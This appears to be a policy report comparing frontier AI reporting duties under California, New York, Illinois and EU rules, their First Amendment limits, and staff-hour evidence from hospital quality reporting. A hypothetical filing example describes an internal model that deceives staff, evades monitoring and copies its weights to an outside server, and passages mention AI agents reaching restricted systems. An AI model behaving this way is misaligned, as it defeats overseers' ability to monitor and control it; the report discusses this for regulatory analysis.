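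The law could have shortened the longer part of the delay only by making OpenAI look for the incident sooner. If it had required developers to search their agents' activity records before each quarterly summary, a search on June 30 might have found the incident after 12 days. But if the incident had happened on July 1, the next search would not have come until the end of September. For incidents spread evenly through the year, the average wait for a search would be about 45 days, roughly the shortest time OpenAI can have taken to find this one. Software that alerts staff as soon as an agent opens a restricted file would be far faster than any periodic search.

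A summary might still have led OpenAI to install such alerts earlier. If its March summary had listed the behaviours it monitored, a knowledgeable official could have noticed that access to other organisations' systems was missing and asked why. The people able to build the alerts would probably have to help explain the monitoring to whoever writes the summary, so a long document could delay the alerts. A one-page list would take them very little time.

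## Annual audits in Illinois and overlapping duties across jurisdictions

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier AI when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Legislators copied most of California's law, including the requirement for confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but added the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

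An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required a yearly audit and a public risk assessment at least every 90 days. Its sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, later carried SB 315 in the House. The new law kept the audit but replaced the public risk assessment with a confidential quarterly summary.

### What the auditor checks

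The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. From then on, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year.

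The audit covers the company's safety framework, its transparency reports, its internal-use summaries, and its compliance with a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reports fall under a separate part of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check them, except where the company has made promises about handling incidents in its framework.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

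Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a short summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access, but the company can keep its redactions, so they may never see the full text. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public might not see the results of an audit begun in 2028 until 2029. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

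Each large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement every year, starting in 2027, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It includes no information about risk, so a company secretary could write it without consulting safety researchers.

### Does the audit produce paper or safety?

METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the company followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. For example, a company might promise in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, without specifying how hard the test should be. It could then pass its audit even if the test was so easy that the result meant nothing.

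An auditor would have noticed Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, but Illinois does not require the kind of review in which METR criticised the company's argument about automated research.

The audit could make safety frameworks worse by encouraging companies to write vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Companies that weaken an existing framework must publish their reasons, which should discourage some of this, but a framework can be vague from the start.

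Defenders can reply that much safety work consists of following procedures. An auditor who discovered that a team had skipped a promised test to meet a launch date would have found a serious safety failure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) stresses that earlier laws rely on documents developers write about themselves. An Illinois auditor can compare a reassuring summary with the company's records, which California officials have no express power to demand.

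The ban on false statements may also lead auditors to examine safety more closely than METR's description suggests. If a company says that its models pose little catastrophic risk, an auditor checking for false statements should ask whether the test results support that claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious auditor might check little beyond whether the claim meets that standard.

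Audits therefore produce more than paperwork, although an audit is much better evidence of whether a company ran its tests than of whether those tests were any good. The auditor writes the report, but the developer's employees have to find records and answer questions, and the law includes no estimate of the hours this takes. Audit firms could also hire experts away from safety work elsewhere, though probably not many, since there are only a handful of companies to audit.

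### Where New York differs from California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in these reporting duties:

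- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. The clock starts once they have enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Illinois has the same deadline.
- A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state's agreement. In California it can choose any reasonable schedule itself.
- Officials may pass the summaries to other government bodies.
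- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the office that administers the law.
- That office can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations.

Under state guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The power to add requirements could matter more than any current difference, because companies cannot be sure the list is complete. Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. In September 2026 her administration announced the office's first full-time hire, with more to follow.

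### One company's filings in 2028

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". AEI's comparison found that the three laws cover the same subjects, but counting the filings is the easiest way to see how much of the work overlaps.

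A hypothetical large frontier developer operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. In 2028 it releases four models, in January, April, July and October, each more capable than the last, and makes one material change to its safety framework. In May, an internal copy of the April model deceives staff, evades their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and copies its weights to an outside server. This is a critical safety incident under the state laws and a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The company resolves the incident ten weeks after first reporting it.

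Several other assumptions affect the count. The company files its first New York disclosure statement on January 1, 2027, so the next is due in 2029. Its ownership and contact details don't change, its Illinois auditor finishes within the year, and the incident poses no imminent danger to life. The company must also publish the EU summaries of its framework and model reports, which the Code does not always require.

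| Filing | Trigger | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Total | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Date | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Disclosure statement | Date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Audit report and summary | Date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public report on a new model | Change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Confidential model report | Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
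| Published framework or summary of it | Change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Full framework sent to the regulator | Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Same as above |
| First incident report | Incident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Later incident reports | Incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **10** | **12** | **15** | **47** | **20** |

Dates trigger 14 of the company's 47 filings, changes trigger 26 and the incident triggers 7. The fifth EU model report is an update, because the incident undermines the company's earlier case that the April model's risks were acceptable. No six-month update is due, since the company replaces its leading model every three months. The table also leaves out the yearly framework reviews, because a review requires a filing only if it leads to a change.

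A company that had not signed the Code would have a less predictable schedule. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, cite EU guidelines under which such companies may receive more requests for information.

### How much of the work is duplication

The 47 filings require only 20 separate documents, so 27 (57 percent) are duplicates. Fifteen of those duplicates take almost no extra work, because the company can satisfy several laws by publishing one document on its website. New York and Illinois both accept a system card that contains the required information. The company only has to meet the strictest version of each rule, such as New York's requirement for a detailed framework and Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries of risk assessments.

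The other twelve duplicates must go to another regulator. Eight are quarterly summaries, which a company could write once by New York's deadlines of January 30, April 30, July 30 and October 30 and send to all three states. A lawyer or administrator could do this without taking time from a safety researcher.

How much work duplicate filings add depends on whether regulators accept the same text. Suppose for simplicity that all 20 originals take equally long. If each of the 27 duplicates takes 5 percent as much work as an original, duplicates account for about 6 percent of the total work. If regulators insist on their own formats and each duplicate takes half as much work as an original, the share rises to about 40 percent. Incompatible forms are therefore a stronger reason to object to duplication than the number of filings.

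The EU's confidential model reports are harder to share across jurisdictions because they go into more detail than a public system card. They are probably among the longest recurring reports, and a company would have to write them even if all the American states agreed on one form.

Duplicate reporting is most likely to interrupt safety work in the May incident. The company can write one short statement in time for the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois and send it to California and the EU as well. But questions from officials in all four places could interrupt the search for the copied weights. A shared contact point for regulators would help more than a longer deadline, since officials need to know quickly about a stolen or escaped model.

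### Recognising one another's reports

The state laws do little to recognise reports filed in other jurisdictions. Illinois can treat a developer as complying with its law if the developer follows an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires both incident reporting and independent audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would not qualify because it requires no audits. New York can accept a federal rule only in place of its own incident reports, and it still requires copies. Neither law gives a company credit for filing in California or with the EU.

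Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), went further. Introduced in February, it would treat developers as having met its publication requirements if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. But it would also shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, so even a legislator who wanted less paperwork might reasonably reject it.

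Sharing reports between states would be a smaller step. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure channel that uses an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's power to pass on internal-use summaries makes this easier, but the proposal would reduce companies' work only if California and Illinois counted a shared summary as filed. The states could also agree on a common form. Much of this would not need new laws, because California and Illinois already let companies propose their own schedules and none of the three laws prescribes a detailed summary format.

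### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress could also pre-empt the state laws by replacing them with a single federal one. President Trump promised such a policy in an executive order in December 2025, and the White House published a framework in March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* says that two earlier attempts in Congress had failed, and it disputes the administration's claim that state rules form a damaging patchwork. State officials have meanwhile carried on. New York had opened its registration portal by November 2026, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

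A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would turn the states' shared approach into one federal framework and override other state law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes the state laws as a possible blueprint, and found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that reflected what the industry already did. This is a reason to doubt that the laws add much work for the leading developers, and also to question how much they improve safety.

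Suppose a federal law kept every state duty in the example above but had one agency receive the reports. The company would make 27 filings instead of 47, but it would still write all 20 documents. Pre-emption of this kind would save administrators some time and spare engineers some repeated questions. To save much of the safety staff's time, Congress would have to remove duties as well as merge them, and so decide whether the audits and quarterly summaries were worth keeping.

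### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI said it would match that commitment. These evaluators could see things that no report would show, such as a test that staff had quietly made easier or a worrying result that nobody had written down. With access to the activity records, an evaluator might have caught the April break-in by one of Anthropic's models within days instead of months, but only if they had looked in the right place.

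The EU Code already requires some outside access. Companies must have independent evaluators test a new model unless it is about as safe as an existing one, or safer, and they must repeat the testing at least every six months for their most capable models. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before a release. For the company with four releases in 2028, that is at least 80 business days, or about a third of the working year. A permanent evaluator would also have access in the months between releases, when much of the risk from internal use arises.

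Embedding evaluators could take more staff time than writing reports. Staff have to give the evaluators access, explain unfamiliar systems and investigate what they find. If one evaluator took up a quarter of an engineer's time, that would be 520 hours a year, compared with the 333 hours per company implied by the Commerce Department's estimate for its quarterly reports. But the engineer would spend many of those hours looking for weaknesses in the company's safeguards, which is safety work.

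An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and a confidentiality agreement could keep the findings from everyone else. Regulators and the public would still need reports to learn what evaluators had found. The arrangement would be much more credible if an agreement let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval and required the company to explain any decision to end their access.

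New York is meanwhile building capacity to check companies' claims. Along with the registration portal, the governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help state officials review companies' safety frameworks. Developers will not pay its staff, but the staff will probably see less than an evaluator working inside a developer would, unless companies agree to give them access.

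## California's social media reports and the courts' test of necessity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that silence people or companies and laws that force them to speak. A mandatory report can count as forced speech. If a company challenges one, a court asks what the state wants to achieve and, under the stricter tests, whether a narrower duty would achieve it. The second question is a test of necessity, like those in the Paperwork Reduction Act and the EU's rule of proportionality, but courts use it mainly to limit the burden on speech, not on staff. In a case about social media, California lost much of a periodic reporting requirement to such a challenge.

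### What AB 587 required

AB 587, enacted in September 2022, applied to social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom said Californians deserved to know how the platforms were affecting public debate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th Circuit*. Twice a year, each company had to send the state's Attorney General

- its current terms of service and any changes since the last report;
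- its definitions, if it had any, of six categories of content: racism or hate speech, radicalization or extremism, false or misleading information, harassment, political interference from abroad, and the distribution of controlled drugs;
- a description of how it moderated content, including any policies on those six categories;
- statistics on the posts it had flagged under them.

A company that left out or misrepresented something material could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day.

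The statistics were the most detailed part. The law listed seven measures, such as how many posts the company had flagged and how often people had viewed them before it acted. The company had to break each measure down by category, type of content, medium, who had flagged the post and who had acted on it. There were 24 of these subdivisions, so each platform had to report at least 168 figures. Engineers could probably have automated most of the counting after the first report.

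### X Corp. v. Bonta

X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued to block the law in September 2023. A district court refused, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. At the hearing, Judge Anthony Johnstone asked whether California could also make the San Francisco Chronicle's opinion page explain how it planned to address ideological balance.

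On September 4, 2024, the appeals court ruled for X Corp. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote that three parts of the report probably violated the First Amendment: the definitions of the six categories, the policies on them and the statistics about them. These parts made a company reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California had argued that the law was only a transparency measure and that no company had to adopt a policy. The court rejected this argument because it would let a state demand almost any information from a business. For example, a state could make a social media company disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some customers might want to know them.

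The requirement to report statistics failed in court along with the requirement to report definitions. Although a count of deleted posts is a fact, companies had to sort the posts into the state's contested categories to produce it.

The court thought narrower duties could still inform consumers. For example, a state might require a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories of content without defining them, or to provide a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. But Smith did not say that either duty would be constitutional. California had not argued that the three parts could survive the strictest test, so the opinion gives little guidance on how a state could show that it needs such information. The reasoning did not depend on the six-month interval or on how many hours the reports took.

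The state settled in February 2025 and conceded that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). A final judgment in March permanently blocked the three parts, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported. It left in place the duty to submit the terms of service and a general description of how the company enforced them. The law professor Eric Goldman called what was left "basically a smoldering wreck" in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*.

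### Three levels of review

Courts apply one of three tests, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains for legislators. Which test they apply depends partly on whether the report is commercial speech (broadly, speech connected with selling something).

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient review, known as *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
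| Intermediate scrutiny, known as *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what a company says, including its opinions on contested matters | The duty serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, with no less restrictive alternative |

Most disclosure laws survive lenient review, but few survive strict scrutiny, and courts have not settled when each test applies. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's required warning about mobile phone radiation under lenient review. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. The same objection could apply to many statements about AI risk, since experts disagree about them at least as much.

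Two later rulings show that states can still require factual reports. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report pricing information to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). But it found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years. The risk report required companies to predict such things as future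 legislation and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The panel considered these to be subjective opinions on a politically contested subject. The ruling was preliminary, and either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to review it, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

In an early test of these rules for AI, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including when the developer collected the data and whether they contain personal information, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). xAI argued that the law forces it to speak and destroys its trade secrets, which are "valuable precisely because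 they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, and thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

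The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI described the industry in general terms and did not show what was distinctive about its own datasets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. That weakens xAI's claim, but xAI may still use data its rivals don't know about.

xAI appealed. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, the Ninth Circuit's judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

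### Four items in a published report

These rulings suggest how courts might treat the contents of an AI developer's report, though none of them concerned reports on catastrophic risk.

The requirement to report security breaches is probably the easiest to defend. The theft of a model's weights is a fact about the company's own operations, like its factories' emissions, and customers who rely on the model have a reason to know about it. A narrow duty would cover what the thief took, when, and who might be affected. It would leave out the weakness the thief exploited, which most readers don't need to know and which could help another attacker. If the stolen model had never been on sale, a court might not consider the report commercial speech and could apply strict scrutiny, but the state's interest in preventing a mass-casualty attack would be very strong.

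A benchmark result, the score a model gets on a standard test, is also factual, and buyers can use it to compare products. But if a law made developers publish an official "danger score", a company could object, as X Corp. did, that the state was imposing its own categories on a disputed subject. Requiring the name of each test, the method and the score would be legally safer.

A judgement that a risk is acceptable is much harder to defend, because it depends on how much danger someone will accept in return for a benefit. The climate panel objected to forced judgements of this kind. A narrower duty would require a company to publish its test results, the limit it had set for itself and whether the model stayed within it, so that readers could form their own opinion. Even this duty might not survive a legal challenge, because the court in X Corp.'s case held that an opinion does not become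 commercial speech just because it is written into a company policy. But a limit on how much a model may help with building a biological weapon is less politically divisive than a definition of hate speech.

A forecast of future capability has the same weakness as the predictions in the climate reports. The state could instead ask how much computing power a company has ordered or which training runs it has scheduled. Those are facts about present plans, and the Commerce Department proposed collecting similar plans in 2024. Officials would then know when to expect a more powerful model, but not what it could do.

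### The same items filed in confidence

Filing reports confidentially does not remove the constitutional problem. Another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, required many online businesses to assess risks to children and give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these assessments were also forced speech (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*). The businesses had to say whether they thought children might see harmful content and then reduce that risk.

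Confidentiality makes a reporting duty narrower, since only a few officials read the report. But the state then can't use the common justification that the report helps customers choose a product, and a court might be less willing to treat it as commercial speech. To defend SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use, California would have to rely mainly on officials' need to oversee that risk.

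That need is clearest for a security breach. Officials could use the technical details to warn other developers or help find the thief, without the company having to reveal the weakness to the public. Confidential filing also suits benchmark results for unreleased models and for biological weapons tests, whose details could help an attacker. It would also answer much of xAI's trade-secret objection, if the agency could keep the information secure.

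If the state required a company to report its judgement that risk is acceptable, it could argue that officials need the company's reasoning to make sense of its results. A court would probably ask why officials could not judge the results themselves. An agency without experts would have a greater practical need for the company's opinion, but the company could reply that the state should hire experts. The case for requiring a confidential forecast is also uncertain. Officials may need to prepare for a capability years before anyone schedules the training, but they could commission forecasts from outside experts.

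The duty that interferes least with speech may not take the least staff time. Once staff have assessed a risk, they can write in a minute that they consider it acceptable, but they may need days to organize their test results. A requirement to report the results would still be easier to defend in court. The climate panel suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring risk reports. The AI equivalent would be to require particular tests or safeguards, which could occupy far more engineers than a report. A company that defeats a reporting law on free-speech grounds might therefore end up facing a more demanding law.

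### Whether AI safety reports would survive

Goldman regards mandatory risk assessments as a form of censorship and expects the children's privacy ruling to help overturn such requirements for AI. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should uphold SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and similar laws, on the grounds that model weights and outputs are mainly tools, not human expression. This is a good argument for rules about models, but a weaker one for mandatory reports, in which the company speaks for itself.

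Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a brief supporting California in xAI's case. *AI and the First Amendment*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that disclosure rules may be unconstitutional if their costs make it harder for smaller companies to compete. That objection comes closest to the complaint about staff time, but it is weak against duties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

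Sokhansanj and Arnold think AI transparency laws can survive court challenges if legislators ask for facts instead of judgements, tie those facts to products and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The climate ruling supports this advice. It also suggests that laws requiring a company to publish its overall assessment of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable than laws requiring dates, test scores or incident details. Courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the same requirement could survive in one state and fail in another.

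Legislators can also protect the factual parts of a law by making them work independently of the rest. In the climate case, the district court still has to decide whether the rules on companies' own emissions can stand without the rules on their suppliers' and customers' emissions. If they can't, California probably won't be able to enforce even the reports the Ninth Circuit allowed.

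## Hospital quality reporting, where staff hours were counted

Courts that review disclosure laws look mainly at the burden on speech. The burden on AI developers' staff is harder to judge, because no developer appears to have published how many hours its reports take. American hospitals and doctors' practices have sent quality data to government and insurers for decades, and researchers have estimated how much work this takes.

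The AI figures published since the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate are not measurements. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work under the department's proposed rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, while the official figure was 333 per company. Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic", which is fair, since the chatbots had no company's time records to work from. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to a first-hand account in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, where they describe writing the pilot for the company's Risk Reports. They name four authors and two internal reviewers and say they put completeness ahead of speed, but give no hours.

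### One hospital's 52 full-time posts

Saraswathula and colleagues (2023), in *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, studied Johns Hopkins Hospital, a large teaching hospital in Baltimore. They listed every quality metric for adult inpatients that the hospital reported to outside organisations in 2018. In early 2019 they interviewed the staff involved and estimated the cost of each activity from the time it took and the pay of the people who did it. They left out work on improving care, so their figures cover only collecting, preparing and reporting the data.

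Reporting 162 metrics took the hospital about 108,478 hours and cost $5.0 million in staff time, plus $0.6 million in vendor fees. At 2,080 hours a year, that is about 52 full-time jobs. The average metric took 670 hours, about twice what the Commerce Department expected a company to spend on a year of AI reports. But the $5.6 million total was about 0.2 percent of the hospital's yearly spending, which Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* (2023) puts at $2.4 billion.

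The cost of a metric depended heavily on how staff collected the data:

| Type of metric | Source of the data | Number | Hours per metric per year | Staff cost per metric per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-based | Codes on bills | 96 | 836 | $37,554 |
| Chart-abstracted | Staff read patients' records | 26 | 691 | $33,871 |
| Electronic | Software extracts data from electronic records | 4 | About 40, judging by the cost | $1,902 |

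Claims-based metrics took about three-quarters of all the staff hours, even though they use data the hospital already collects for billing. The researchers had expected chart-abstracted metrics to take the most time, since someone has to read each record. According to RevCycleIntelligence's *Study*, they suspect that the difficulty lies in describing a patient's health accurately in billing codes. A code for a second illness, or a note that the patient already had it on arrival, may not change the bill, but it can change the hospital's score, which is adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals therefore employ specialists to check the records and improve the coding. Some of this work makes the scores more accurate, but some of it may only make the hospital look better.

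Doctors probably did little of the reporting work at Johns Hopkins. The work cost an average of about $46 an hour, which is low for a doctor's time and more typical of the coding and quality specialists hospitals hire for it.

These figures come from a single hospital, whose staff estimated their hours months afterwards. A famous teaching hospital may also report more than most, although 97 of the 162 metrics apply to hospitals nationwide. But other evidence suggests the total is not unusual. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites preliminary results from a survey of 20 health systems, each of which needed the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time employees for quality measurement. It also cites a 2013 analysis of another academic medical centre, where measurement cost about 1 percent of patient-care revenue.

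### Who does the work in doctors' practices

Clinicians did much more of the reporting work in doctors' practices. In November 2014, Casalino, Gans and colleagues surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen practices for *US Physician Practices Spend More Than $15.4 Billion Annually*, and 394 responded. One leader in each practice estimated how long doctors and other staff spent on quality measures required by outside bodies, such as Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The estimates of their combined time averaged 15.1 hours a week per doctor.

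| Staff | Hours per doctor per week | Cost per doctor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.6 | $19,494 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 0.9 | $2,840 |
| Registered nurses | 1.4 | $1,966 |
| Practical nurses and medical assistants | 6.6 | $7,288 |
| Administrators | 0.9 | $5,262 |
| IT staff | 0.3 | $630 |
| Billing, coding and records staff | 2.3 | $2,588 |
| **Total** | **15.1** | **$40,069** |

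Over 52 weeks this comes to 785 hours, or 0.38 of a full-time post, for each doctor. The people who treat patients did about three-quarters of the work. Doctors did 17 percent of it but accounted for almost half the cost, because their time is expensive. Casalino and colleagues calculate that a doctor could see about nine more patients a week in the 2.6 hours spent on this work.

Staff spent 12.5 of the 15.1 hours entering information into medical records solely for outside quality measures. Collecting and sending the finished data took 0.7 hours. Less frequent deadlines would have saved little time, because staff had to record the information whenever they saw a patient.

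Forty-six percent of the practices said it was a significant burden to deal with measures that were similar but not identical. For example, one Medicare programme and most private health plans used different thresholds, 8 and 9 percent, for the same diabetes blood test. State and regional agencies used 1,367 measures, and only a fifth appeared in more than one programme.

These estimates may be too high. Practices that resented the measures had more reason to respond, and one person had to guess how long colleagues spent on each task. The yearly figure also assumes no weeks off. The Physicians Foundation, a doctors' organisation, funded the study. On the other hand, the researchers trimmed extreme answers and left out the cost of computers and office space. Even if the true figure were half as large, clinicians would be losing noticeable time to reporting.

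Practices also doubted that the measures were useful. Only 27 percent thought the measures represented the quality of care at least moderately well, and 28 percent used their scores to decide what to improve. But patient outcomes are better evidence of whether patients benefit than the opinions of people who have to fill in the forms.

### How published death rates changed heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York named hospitals from December 1990 and individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania named both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look worse.

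The adjustment was imperfect because surgeons often knew more about a patient's condition than the analysts did. A surgeon could therefore improve a published score by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

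An invented example shows how a published death rate could mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are fairly healthy and have a 1 percent chance of dying if they have the operation. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10 percent chance of dying with the operation and 20 percent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, they should expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8 percent. If they refuse ten of the very ill patients, expected deaths among the 90 they operate on fall to 1.8, and the published rate falls to 2 percent. But two of the ten refused patients would also be expected to die, which raises total expected deaths to 3.8.

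Early studies of New York reported large improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) covered all elderly Medicare patients in the United States who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, as well as those who had bypass surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so a report card should not affect who is admitted with one.

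They compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country over the same years. For the illness of bypass patients, their equation was, in simplified form,

ln(h) = A + B + pL + controls + error.

Here h is the average severity of illness among a hospital's bypass patients before treatment, A accounts for lasting differences between states, and B accounts for nationwide changes in a given year. L is 1 where report cards were in force and 0 elsewhere. If p is negative, hospitals with report cards operated on healthier patients than the national trend would predict.

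Hospitals in the two states shifted surgery towards healthier patients and performed more operations, and costs rose. Patients and hospitals became better matched, and more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* says may be better equipped for complex cases. But on balance health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients and society, at least in the short run.

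The result depends on assuming that nothing else changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania at about the same time. With only two states, another change is hard to rule out. The data also stop in 1994, and hospitals may have needed longer to improve.

Later research is mixed. Joynt and colleagues (2012) found that heart attack patients were less likely to receive angioplasty, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, in states that published results for the procedure. This fits with doctors avoiding risky patients, but overall death rates were about the same as in other states. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from several studies that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when they are public. If so, a confidential report would lead to less gaming but also less improvement.

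A systematic review by Fung and colleagues (2008) found that publishing performance data encouraged hospitals to start improvement projects, but that its effect on care was uncertain. Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) reviewed 12 studies for Cochrane and found that publication might slightly improve some patient outcomes but made little or no difference to which providers patients chose. They considered the evidence weak. After decades of reporting, the burden on hospitals is large and fairly well documented, but the benefits are probably small and still uncertain.

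### Removing measures that cost too much

Measures are easier to add than to remove. Medicare's hospital programme began by asking for 10 measures, and hospitals that didn't submit them faced a 0.4 percent cut in payments. According to *Financial impact of reducing door-to-balloon time in ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, 99 percent of acute care hospitals took part, and the programme soon grew to 21 measures, with more planned.

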